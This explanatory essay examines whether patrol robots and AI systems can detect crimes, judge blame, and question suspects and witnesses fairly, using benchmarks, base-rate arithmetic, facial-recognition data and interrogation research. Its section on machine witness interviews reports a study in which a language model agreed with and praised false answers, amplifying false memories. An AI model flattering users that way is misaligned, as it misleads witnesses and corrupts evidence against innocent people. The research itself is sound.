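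Yao and colleagues found that a newer commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was strongly biased towards not flagging behaviour as anomalous. They cut footage from two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one to three seconds and asked the model whether each contained anomalous behaviour. With one typical prompt and three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, every flag was correct, but the model caught only 4% of the abnormal clips. When they added a list of acts to look for, such as fighting and theft, recall rose to 53% and precision fell to 81%. That was the best result on ShanghaiTech, with an F1 score of 0.64 (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are). On CHAD, the best F1 was only 0.48, even though its pictures are sharper.

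*Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) also reports that models without special training tended to answer "normal" when uncertain, and that they confused violence with property crime. In *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025) treated the tendency to answer "normal" as a defect and added what they call a criminal bias to the last stage of the model's reasoning. F1 rose by 11.8 percentage points on low-resolution footage. This may be a good trade-off for a shop reviewing last night's recordings. But if a robot that can stop people had a built-in bias towards suspicion, somebody would have to justify that bias to the people it stops.

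Special training can do much better. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026), a small model with extra training on the task reached 98% precision and 86% recall on clips from UCF-Crime. VERA, a method that refines the questions put to a model instead of giving it extra training, had 98% recall but only 58% precision. The trained model's result shows that software can learn to pick out footage of crimes. However, roughly half the clips in that test showed an anomaly, while almost nobody on an ordinary street is committing a crime at a given moment. Precision falls steeply when the target is that rare.

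*CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the legal question because it tests whether a model can tell the permitted version of an act from the forbidden one. It contains 2,950 videos, with each event labelled alongside its scene and details. Crossing the road on a zebra crossing with a green light counts as normal, for example, while jaywalking counts as an anomaly, and climbing a cliff is abnormal only without safety gear. The best system, which Yu and colleagues trained for the purpose, identified the event correctly in 57% of cases and the exact anomaly in 32%, though several of the rival models were already old. The second task has many more possible answers, so the difficulty of judging context is not the only reason for the lower score. Even so, 32% is low when all the distinctions are visible on screen.

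*Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested existing models on dashcam recordings of accidents and found that they did markedly worse when they had to infer who was legally responsible. The paper's own system did better by first writing a case report, with the sequence of events, the causes and the relevant statutes, before choosing an answer. Traffic law suits this approach because lanes, lights and positions settle many questions of fault.

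Even a perfect score on a test such as VESSI's would not show that a model can judge guilt as a court does. The people who marked the frames watched the same footage as the software and recorded whether the activity was recognisable, so a model that always agreed with them would match an attentive person at a monitor. A court also hears evidence from outside the footage, such as testimony from the owner of the bicycle.

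### What a robot would need in order to judge morally

Moral transgressions are harder to define than legal ones because moral rules aren't published. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), the psychologist Malle and the computer scientist Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements. The first is a system of norms. The second is a moral vocabulary for rules, breaches and responses such as blaming or forgiving. The third is moral cognition and affect, the ability to detect and evaluate breaches, along with any feelings that go with it. The fourth is moral decision-making and action, in which norms guide the agent's own actions. The fifth is moral communication, which includes criticising people and dealing with their excuses and apologies. Malle and Scheutz are describing what ordinary people expect of one another, and they leave aside what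 "true" moral competence might be.

They also think a robot can have some of the elements without the rest, so designers can choose the ones its job requires. A patrol robot that only flags scenes for an officer needs norms, some way to represent them and the half of moral cognition that detects violations. If it also warns people, it needs some moral communication. Playing a recorded reminder is only the easy part of that, since the person may reply with a good excuse. A robot that decides whom to stop needs nearly all the elements. It has to assess blame and apply norms to its own conduct, for instance by letting a jaywalker go when she is running towards an injured child.

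Emotion is probably the part of moral judgement that a robot could most easily do without. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgement requires emotion, though they warn that a coldly worded verdict about someone who hit a child could upset the people who hear it.

Their T-shirt example shows that detecting a breach is not enough to assign blame. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, and about three-quarters of people judge this intentional. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they no longer doubt that she stole it deliberately. If they learn instead that she had tried it on and forgotten to take it off, the same act looks like an accident. To judge blame, people consider what the person caused, what she intended, and what she could and should have done instead.

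Malle and Scheutz thought software could handle such cases by picking up on phrases like "needed a shirt" and "forgot to take it off". Language models can now do that easily. But the sentences describe Sharon's state of mind directly, while a camera at the shop door would record only a woman walking out in a T-shirt.

Norms depend on the setting. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle points out that punching someone is acceptable only in certain roles or situations, which a boxing referee understands without thinking. He suggests that robots could learn norms as children do, by watching what people regularly do and how others react when someone breaks a norm, and by being told what the norms are. These reactions are useful evidence, but anomaly detectors typically ignore them. If a man rides off on a bicycle and a woman runs after him shouting, her reaction suggests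 that he may have taken it without consent.

Malle is optimistic partly because he expects robots of the near future to have narrow roles. A care robot must learn how to behave in a home for the elderly, but not in a kindergarten. A traffic robot at one junction also has few norms to learn. A robot that patrols a whole town centre has many more, because a market, a protest and a stag party may all occupy the same square on one Saturday, and different behaviour is acceptable at each. Some critics hold that no machine could ever acquire moral understanding, whereas Malle treats it as a daunting design problem.

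Recent tests give him partial support. *VideoNorms* (2025) gives a model a scene, a transcript and a specific norm, and asks whether the behaviour follows or violates the norm. The harder version also asks for evidence, such as a quoted phrase or a gesture. This is a fair test of applying a norm, but the robot on the square must first work out which norm applies. *EgoNormia* (2025) also tests that step, using videos filmed from a participant's point of view. It found that the models did worse than humans, mainly because they misjudged which norms made sense in a situation and which should take priority. Those models are more than a year and a half old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

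Robots may also judge inconsistently. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) found that language models judging videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras applied norms inconsistently when recommending a call to the police. Amazon had said it was exploring using such models in Astro, its home security robot. A householder can ignore a bad recommendation, but the police may reach the person outside the door before anyone notices the mistake.

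### The woman with the rifle

*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical case that combines these difficulties. Some people are in an abandoned building playing airsoft, a game in which players shoot plastic pellets at each other from realistic replica guns. A bystander reports them for trespassing, and a police officer sends a drone ahead to look around. The drone's camera picks up a woman shooting at a man with a rifle, and the drone fires its Taser at her.

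The software in this story is almost right about the act, since she did aim a rifle-shaped object at a man and pull the trigger, but it is wrong about the circumstances, because the gun was a toy and the man had agreed to the game. She intended to score a point. The only reported offence was trespassing, which the players may well have committed.

A longer look might have helped, because players usually wear goggles, and someone who has been hit tends to raise a hand and walk off unhurt. But if the gun had been real, the man might have died in those extra seconds, so a designer cannot simply program the drone to wait. Colledanchise notes that such scenes deceive humans too, and cites three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. Such mistakes are a reason not to demand perfection from robots, though an officer at the scene can at least shout a question first.

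### What does "suspicious" mean?

Marketing and press coverage of Knightscope's real-world security robots suggested that they could recognise suspicious people, vehicles and packages, which is a vaguer task than recognising a rifle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asks what such a robot is looking for, since no law forbids being suspicious and somebody has to decide which features count as suspicious.

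EFF warns that if the designers treat hoods as suspicious, the robot may single out young people of colour. If they treat fast movement as suspicious, it may harass a jogger or someone hurrying through the rain. If they train it on police mugshots, it will learn from a record of whom the police arrested, and EFF argues that racism in the justice system would then lead the software to treat people of colour as suspicious. EFF does not show that Knightscope built its robots in any of these ways, and because the company has not disclosed its criteria, these predictions are hard to check.

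Reasonable suspicion, the legal standard for a stop, is stricter than suspicion in the everyday sense because it must rest on facts the officer can state, such as "He cut the lock and looked over his shoulder twice." A suspicion score of 0.87 is not such a fact, even if the software is usually right, because a judge cannot tell whether the score came from the person's bolt cutters or his hood. Cavasin and colleagues' system at least stores the frame, the time and the question behind each flag, so an officer can check the original footage. A patrol robot could do the same and name the act it detected, without having to call it suspicious.

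## How often would a robot accuse the innocent?

Even a robot that names the act it has detected and keeps the footage will sometimes name an act that never happened. How many innocent people it accuses depends on the software's error rates and on how common the offence is among the people it watches. Better software can reduce the errors, but when an offence is rare, even a small error rate produces a lot of false accusations.

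### One detector, two offences

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the people who commit an offence and wrongly flags 5% of the people who don't. Both rates are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy. (SUPCON's claim of more than 95% accuracy for the T2 can't replace them, because one figure doesn't reveal both rates.)

At a junction where 20% of riders have no helmet, 1,000 riders include 200 offenders, and the detector flags 190 of them. It also flags 40 of the 800 riders who are wearing helmets. So 190 of the 230 flags, or about 83%, are correct.

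Now suppose a detector with the same error rates looks for thieves, and 1 passer-by in 1,000 is a thief. Among 100,000 people there are 100 thieves, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 people who have stolen nothing. Only 95 of the 5,090 flags are right, about 1.9%, so the robot accuses more than 50 innocent people for every thief it flags.

The share of flagged people who are in fact offenders is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it as:

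PPV = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here s is the share of offenders the detector flags, b is the base rate (the share of the people observed who have committed the offence) and f is the false-positive rate (the share of innocent people the detector flags). The fraction divides the number of offenders flagged by the total number of people flagged.

The same rule is easier to apply using odds. Before the alert, the odds that a given passer-by is a thief are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by s/f, which is 19 here, so they rise to 19 to 999, which is still very low. If a second check with the same error rates also pointed to theft, it would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the probability to about 27%. A third would raise it to about 87%. This only works if the checks go wrong for different reasons. Running the same clip through the same model again would mostly repeat the mistake, whereas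 the stallholder has information that isn't in the clip.

Precision measured in real tests also falls when crimes are rarer. The small trained model's 98% precision on UCF-Crime, where about half the clips showed an anomaly, implies that it wrongly flagged a little under 2% of the normal clips. With the same error rates on a street where 1 clip in 1,000 showed a crime, only about 5% of its flags would be right.

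Police could raise the base rate by having the robot assess only people who have just put goods in a pocket, since a far larger share of them will be thieves. But the innocent people in that group are also the ones who look most like thieves, such as the woman who paid for her honey ten minutes ago, so the false-positive rate would rise too. An error rate measured on ordinary pedestrians would be a poor guide to how often the robot would wrongly accuse people like her.

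The rate also applies each time someone walks past, so at 5%, a person who passes the robot every working day can expect about one false accusation a month. The errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, because software that misreads someone's coat one day is likely to misread it the next.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 83% or 1.9% is acceptable depends on what follows a flag. Let p be the probability that a person is guilty, C1 the cost of punishing someone innocent and C2 the cost of releasing someone guilty, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Punishing then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C1, and releasing has an expected cost of p·C2. Punishing is the less costly choice when (1 − p)·C1 is smaller than p·C2, which rearranges to:

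p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The English jurist William Blackstone made the best-known comparison of these two errors in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If that means a wrongful punishment is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. But Blackstone didn't say that ten was the limit. Someone who would let twenty guilty people go to spare one innocent person would need a probability of guilt above 0.95.

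The theft detector falls far short of either figure. It catches 95 thieves in 100,000 passers-by, so for 10 of every 11 flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only nine or ten of the 99,900 innocent people. That is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500. The assumed rate was 1 in 20, so the software would have to cut its false accusations by a factor of about 500 without missing any more thieves.

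Even that would only make the average flag good enough. Blackstone's ratio is about each person punished, and a group of flags that are 91% right on average may include some near-certainties and some that are little better than guesses. A system that acts on individuals needs a trustworthy probability for each one, and a confidence score isn't one. (Whether any probability, however high, is enough to find someone guilty is a separate dispute.)

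A warning needs a much lower threshold because a mistaken warning does so little harm. If a city thinks that wrongly reminding a rider about a helmet is no worse than missing a rider without one, C1 equals C2 and the threshold is 0.5, which the helmet detector easily meets.

Being stopped is worse. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police cameras in London misidentified in February 2024, described the stop as "intimidating" and "aggressive". American law still lets officers stop people when the chance that they are guilty is well below 50%. Under the formula, that treats missing an offender as worse than briefly stopping an innocent person. One defence is that a stop can clear an innocent person within minutes. But stopping people on a 1.9% chance is justified only if letting one thief walk away is more than 50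 times as bad as stopping one innocent shopper.

A wrongful conviction does much more harm than a stop and is harder to put right, so C1 is far larger and the threshold for conviction has to be far higher. Courts have generally refused to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", and the Supreme Court has refused to put one on probable cause.

### What live facial recognition shows

Nobody publishes comparable figures for robots that detect theft. The best field data on machines that pick people out of a crowd come from live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The London watchlist has about 17,000 people on it, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The software scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1 and alerts officers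 if the score reaches a threshold, which some British forces set at 0.6.

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 10 of the 2,077 resulting alerts were false. The force has not published an annual report for 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner gave a slightly higher count of 12 false alerts "last year", probably for a different twelve months.

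The newest complete figures come from Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which covers a trial that ended on 31 October 2026 after 100 deployments.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Correct share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | About 1 in 300,000 | 99.5% |
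| Metropolitan Police fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Not given | 1 | About 1 in 470,000 | Unknown |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | About 1 in 153,000 | 97% |
| British Transport Police, London rail trial | Over 500,000 | Only one reported | 1 | About 1 in 500,000 | None reported correct |

The Croydon figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, and the railway figures come from Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

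Police forces usually advertise false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned. Western Australia's nine false alerts were 0.00065% of the faces scanned but 3% of the alerts. The first percentage is close to the false-positive rate and describes the risk to someone walking past. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second, because it bears on whether the person in front of her is the one on the list. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* similarly objects that the smaller percentage measures how rarely a scan goes wrong, not whether the police had enough evidence to act. The number of faces scanned can also exceed the number of people, since somebody who walks past the van twice can be counted twice.

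The rail trial shows why the difference matters. Its rate of false alerts per face was, if anything, lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but the £320,000 exercise did not lead directly to any arrests, and the only match that Liang reports was false. Presumably few people on the watchlist walked past and were recognisable to the cameras, so there were no correct alerts to outnumber the false one. The same may have happened to a lesser degree at the Perth Royal Show, where the cameras produced 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, about a third of the usual rate in the Western Australian trial. If the software made errors there as often as elsewhere, one or two of the 15 alerts were false.

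In London, about 1 face in 1,450 triggered a correct alert, so the people the cameras found were about as rare as the thieves in the example. The alerts were reliable because the false-positive rate was about 1 in 300,000, far lower than the 1 in 10,500 that the theft detector would need. Machines can therefore search for rare people without accusing many innocent ones, at least on this task.

However, recognising a face is a much narrower task than recognising a theft. A court or an investigator has already decided that the person on the watchlist is of interest, so the software only has to match a face, not work out who owned the property. The field figures also omit people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed, because nobody knows how many walked past, so they can't be used to calculate s.

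A correct alert doesn't mean the person has done anything wrong, either. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from its 2,067 correct alerts, fewer than one for every two. Many watchlists include people under court restrictions, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. In Western Australia, 146 of the people identified were registered sex offenders, and police were concerned about the welfare of another ten. When Reuters watched a deployment in central London, officers questioned a man over an alert about court-imposed restrictions and then let him go.

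The mistakes mostly had mild consequences because officers checked the alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that of the ten people the system wrongly picked out, officers didn't stop four and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert, though other kinds of face matching have led to wrongful arrests.

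Western Australia's alerts were right 97% of the time, which is above Blackstone's threshold of 91%, but the police force tells the public that an alert is not, by itself, grounds for arrest. This policy is consistent with the formula, which only compares punishing with releasing. An officer on the street can also ask for a name and look at the photograph. When that check takes five minutes, arresting someone without it is hard to defend, even if 97% of alerts are right.

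### Do the errors fall evenly?

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some people. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent people in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the crowd, and 5% in the remaining tenth. The overall rate is only 1.4%, but the smaller group receives more than a third of the false accusations. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) therefore argues that police should examine error rates group by group, because a high false-positive rate can expose a group to more surveillance and wrongful suspicion.

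Eight of the ten people whom London's cameras falsely matched in the year to September 2025 were black. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were black and errors fell at random, eight or more of the ten would be black about 5% of the time, which is borderline. If only three in ten were black, this would happen about 0.2% of the time, making chance a poor explanation. The watchlist matters too, because software tends to confuse people with others of the same sex and ethnicity. A watchlist with many young black men will produce more false matches for young black men even if the algorithm treats every pair of faces alike.

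Controlled studies avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers know who took part. Cambridge University researchers tested the system that Essex Police used. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people the system misidentified were black, although black people made up about a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance. If errors fell at random, a result like this would happen about 4% of the time. Still, six errors are too few to show how large the difference is, or to be confident that it would appear in another test.

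The study had firmer evidence that the system was significantly more likely to recognise black participants who were on the list, and that it recognised men more often than women. This imbalance makes a wanted black man more likely to be caught than a wanted white man who walks past the same camera, though it doesn't lead to false accusations. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) says that the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, also found the algorithm most effective on black men, but did not consider the difference statistically significant. The laboratory found no significant bias in false matches at the three threshold settings that the force lists. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that critics dispute a similar claim by the Metropolitan Police about the laboratory's tests of the Met's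 software.

The evidence of unequal false matches is clearer for retrospective searches, in which police compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a large database of photographs. POST reports that tests in 2025 on a commonly used algorithm found more false positives for black and Asian faces. The highest rate was 9.9%, for black women at one threshold. These results don't carry over directly to the street cameras, which use different software and much shorter lists. The British government plans to give police a newer algorithm in 2027 that did well in independent tests for accuracy and bias. It also plans to require forces to show independent evidence that their systems don't discriminate.

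A system that makes ten mistakes a year harms few people, but it may take many years of street data to show whether those mistakes fall unfairly on some groups. Laboratory tests can produce more errors by using a larger watchlist or a looser matching threshold, but this makes them less like real street conditions.

Equal error rates wouldn't make every accusation equally reliable, either. If two groups had the same s and f but theft was half as common in one, the theft detector's flags would be right about 0.9% of the time in that group and 1.9% in the other. An innocent person would have the same risk of being flagged in both groups, but an officer who trusted every flag equally would be wrong more often about the group that stole less.

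### Aldo the drug dog

American courts have already had to decide how to treat accusations from a source that can't explain them. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the source was a German shepherd called Aldo. Officer William Wheetley had pulled over Clayton Harris's truck because its number plate had expired. Harris was visibly nervous, had an open can of beer, and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley walked Aldo around it, and the dog signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley then searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, none of which Aldo had been trained to detect. Some weeks later Wheetley stopped Harris again. Aldo signalled at the same door, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

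Florida's supreme court held that prosecutors had to produce a drug-detection dog's field record, including how often it had signalled when there were no drugs. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a court should ask whether all the facts would make a reasonably prudent person think a search would find evidence of a crime, rather than apply a fixed checklist. She argued that field records can mislead. If a dog misses drugs, officers usually don't search the car, so nobody records the miss. If it signals and they find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. She considered controlled tests a better guide because the testers know where the drugs are. If a genuine organisation has certified the dog after such a test, a court may presume that its signal gives probable cause for a search, but the defendant must have the chance to challenge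 the test, the training and the handler.

The case offers some support for using machines. It suggests that a court could rely on a detector without knowing how it reaches its results, and could accept good controlled tests without demanding years of street data. But the ruling was about a dog, and it doesn't require courts to treat software the same way.

The analogy is weakest on base rates. A controlled test measures s and f, but how often a signal is right also depends on the share of cars carrying drugs. If half the cars in the test contain drugs, a dog with the error rates assumed above will be right 95% of the time it signals. If it sniffed every car in a town where 1 in 1,000 carried drugs, it would be right 1.9% of the time. Aldo sniffed a truck whose driver was already behaving nervously, which made drugs more likely before the sniff. When a patrol robot scans everyone in a market,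 there is no such prior reason to suspect the people it flags.

Kagan's reasons for distrusting field records also apply less well to a robot. A robot can store what its sensors record, so reviewers can check a sample of the people it didn't flag for misses. A false theft alert also usually can't be explained by a lingering smell, as a dog's alert sometimes can. A judge could therefore reasonably want field data from a robot's owner, even though similar data would be poor evidence about a dog.

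Aldo's signal also justified only a search of the truck, which could confirm or refute it within minutes. It didn't establish that Harris had committed a crime, and a dog's signal can't show whether the driver knew drugs were there.

Harris's lawyer could question Wheetley about how he had trained Aldo. A defendant accused by a robot would need similar information, such as the robot's test results, its threshold and its error rates for people who resemble her. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* points out that outside companies often supply police facial recognition and limit access to the model, its training data and its evaluation, so the officer who testifies may not know the answers.

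## Can a robot question a suspect fairly?

A short conversation can clear up many false accusations. When the patrol robot at the market flags the woman who pocketed the honey, she may have a receipt, or the stallholder may remember that she paid. But an officer who is already sure she stole it may press her until she confesses, even if she is innocent.

### Directions, witnesses and suspects

Police officers ask questions for different purposes. "Which way did the tram go?" carries almost no risk for the person who answers, and a robot could ask it using ordinary speech software. Asking for a name is more serious because the police can check it against their records. In *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court* (2004), the US Supreme Court upheld a Nevada law that requires people to give their name when an officer stops them on reasonable suspicion.

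In a witness interview, the questioner wants a full and accurate account from someone who isn't under suspicion. The main danger is that the questions alter what the witness remembers. An interrogator generally seeks incriminating statements or a confession, according to Thomasen's draft paper on robot interrogators, *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire!* (2012). The interrogator has to persuade the suspect to talk and judge whether the answers are true.

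A police officer can start by questioning a woman as a witness ("Did you see anyone take a jar of honey?") and within a minute be questioning her as a suspect ("What's in your pocket?"). The officer may not notice the change. A robot's designers would have to decide when it happens, because the woman's legal protections may depend on it.

### How innocent people come to confess

Thomasen describes the Reid technique, one of the leading methods of interrogation in North America. It begins with a non-accusatory interview, in which the investigator watches the suspect's reactions for signs of lying. If the investigator decides the suspect is guilty, a nine-step interrogation follows. The investigator makes the crime seem less blameworthy and may lie about the evidence. In the honey case, the investigator might tell the woman that anyone with a crying child can forget to pay, and that a camera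 recorded everything.

These tactics can work on innocent people too. Kassin's *On the Psychology of Confessions* describes how being innocent can make a suspect's position worse. Investigators misjudge an innocent person as guilty in the first interview. She gives up her right to silence because she assumes anyone can see she is telling the truth. Her denials then provoke a harsher interrogation, and some common techniques lead people to confess falsely. About two decades ago, Kassin reported that 15 to 25% of the wrongful convictions discovered by then had included a confession. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review more recent research, which still finds that certain tactics produce false confessions and that some people are especially vulnerable to them.

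Presuming guilt at the start causes much of the harm, through a process psychologists call behavioural confirmation. Someone forms a belief about another person, acts on it, and so provokes behaviour that seems to prove the belief right. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room*, tested this with 104 psychology students, who worked in pairs as interrogator and suspect. Half of the suspects were guilty of a mock theft and half were innocent. The experimenters led some interrogators to expect a guilty suspect and others an innocent one.

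Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and more often judged the suspect guilty. They also pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent. Neutral observers who listened to recordings found these interrogators' suspects more defensive and somewhat more guilty, so the expectation had changed how the suspects came across to people who didn't share it.

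### Detective Smith

A robot has no hunches about a suspect, but a person has to write its questions. In *The guilt machine*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Kambel (2022) repeated the experiment with a robot as the interrogator. Twenty participants, mostly fellow students, read a story about a stolen laptop and imagined themselves in it. In the guilty version they took the laptop from a locked cabinet, and in the innocent version they knocked at the door, got no answer and left. They had ten minutes to prepare a defence, in which they could lie but not confess.

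Pepper, a friendly-looking humanoid robot, then introduced itself as Detective Smith. It asked participants where they had been for the past hour, then asked six questions that presumed either guilt or innocence. The researcher, behind a screen, triggered each question and added prompts such as "are you sure of this" when a reply was short. Pepper itself did not process the answers. Each of the four combinations of suspect and question set had only five participants.

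The suspects correctly identified whether the robot presumed guilt or innocence in 70% of the guilt-presuming interviews and 80% of the others. On a ten-point scale, they rated the pressure to confess at 5.8 on average when it presumed guilt and 3.7 when it presumed innocence, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also said they had been friendlier to the robot that presumed innocence.

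Kambel then played recordings to people online. Listeners in a preliminary check could not reliably tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, or tell the two sets of questions apart. For the main test he chose the eight recordings that best fitted their conditions, two per condition, and 197 people each judged one. They thought suspects were more defensive when the robot presumed guilt, and the firmest denials came from innocent suspects facing that robot. But the presumption made no significant difference to the listeners' verdicts. They judged about 80% of the suspects innocent, including those who were guilty in the story.

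The result is only weakly reassuring. The 197 listeners heard only eight suspects, so one nervous voice or one good alibi could shift the figures for a whole condition. Choosing the best-fitting recordings probably also exaggerated how different the two robots sounded. The experiment couldn't show whether questioning by a robot leads to false confessions, because nobody was allowed to confess.

Kambel suggests that the listeners may have sided with the human because they didn't trust a robot to judge. That could help a suspect in front of a jury, but it wouldn't change what the machine reported to the police. Detective Smith also never interpreted an answer, which was an important part of the process that Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky studied. A language model could add that step if it treated a defensive reply as a sign of guilt and wrote a sharper question in response.

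### Machines that interview witnesses

AI already questions some witnesses for the police. The American company TRULEO sells a service that lets an officer at a car accident, for example, send witnesses to a phone line, where an AI questions them and writes a structured statement. Another TRULEO product lets residents near a crime scene call or text an AI anonymously. The company claims that fatigue and unconscious bias don't affect these interviews. In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, forensic psychologists May and Milne object that AI is entering investigations quickly and without acceptable scientific standards.

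Washington State University is developing a more cautious design, an app that suggests follow-up questions during domestic violence calls but leaves the officer to ask them, according to New Atlas' *AI legal agent designed to guide police during domestic violence calls*. Suggested questions can still steer an interview. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) says police could use language models to find the legal elements of an offence that a witness's statement hasn't covered. If the missing element is intention, the obvious next question is "Did she look as though she meant to steal it?", and a witness who wants to help may say yes.

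Some early experiments favoured robots. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers* (2013), Bethel, Eakin and colleagues showed 101 people a slideshow of a crime. Either a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO then interviewed them and slipped in false details. The human's false details damaged the witnesses' memories, but the robot's had no effect, even though the scripts were identical and the human interviewers were told to be as robotic as possible. In Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, the robotics researcher Bilge Mutlu suggests that people pick up cues from a human's behaviour but don't know how to read a robot's.

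Children are particularly open to suggestion, so a robot might be most useful with them. In a similar experiment, a robot misled children less than a human did, according to Mother Jones' *Kids Are Especially Tough to Interview About Abuse. Are Robots the Solution?* (2020). In *Robot-Mediated Interviews* (Wood, 2013), a child-sized robot called KASPAR and a human each interviewed British schoolchildren aged seven to nine about a recent event at school. The children behaved much the same with both, though the length of the interviews and where the children looked differed. However, talking about a pleasant school event is very different from talking about abuse. Mother Jones also raises the ethical concern that a child may confide in a robot without realising that investigators are listening out of sight.

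A chatbot gave a much worse result. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned all but a control group about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Some participants answered in a written survey, others typed to a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third group talked to a language model told to agree with their answers and reinforce them. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the model called the answer correct, repeated the detail about the car and praised the person's attention to detail. Everyone, including the control group, then took a memory test, and another a week later.

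| How the participants were questioned | False memories straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not questioned | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real. The language model's group began with more than three times as many false memories as the control group, but within a week the control group had formed enough new ones, without any chatbot, to close much of the gap. People were also more confident in the false memories that the language model had encouraged, even a week later, and juries tend to believe witnesses who sound sure.

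The study is good evidence against an interviewer that asks leading questions and flatters the answers. It is weaker evidence against a neutral one, because the scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the written survey and no human interviewer took part for comparison. Still, language models often agree with their users without being told to, so a police force couldn't assume that its own system would stay neutral.

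The two experiments may be compatible, since NAO mentioned false details, while the language model also confirmed and embellished them. The survey misled people without any social presence, so a machine's questions are unlikely to be harmless in general. Mutlu's explanation might also imply that robots will become more misleading as people get used to them. But Chan and colleagues found that the people least familiar with chatbots formed more false memories.

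Later work has mostly studied research interviews, which have much lower stakes. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that recent AI interviewers get answers comparable to those human interviewers get, at much lower cost, but that researchers have paid less attention to how the machines behave from moment to moment. In police work, that behaviour may matter more than how much people say, because praising a wrong answer can produce a longer and more detailed statement.

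### What a machine could do better

The best argument for machine questioning is that people can inspect it. Kambel points out that human interrogators' biases are hidden, whereas a robot's have to be somewhere in its programming. A defence lawyer could read Detective Smith's questions, find the ones that presume guilt and ask the police to remove them. Every suspect would then hear the improved questions. Retraining thousands of officers is slower, and nobody can check how each of them behaves in every interview.

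A robot also doesn't lose its temper, get tired or take a denial personally. It can record everything from its first word, including what it said before the suspect agreed to talk. Many police officers record interviews too, but they can still speak to the suspect privately before the recording starts. With a complete recording, a judge doesn't have to choose between two people's memories of the conversation, and researchers can count leading questions across thousands of interviews.

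A fixed script can keep a robot from following up on what a suspect says. If the woman at the market replies that her sister paid, the robot should ask where her sister is, not whether she has visited the market before. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a compromise for research interviews. People write the main questions in advance, and the AI may add only follow-ups to them. One part of the system checks whether an earlier answer already covers a question, another rewords questions to fit the conversation, and a third writes the follow-ups. This keeps the interview on questions that the researcher can justify.

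A police version could have the same limits, but pressure on the suspect would come from the follow-up questions. The research system also writes these with some deliberate randomness, so two people who give the same answer may hear different questions. That hardly matters in a survey, but a suspect who got the tougher questions would have reason to complain.

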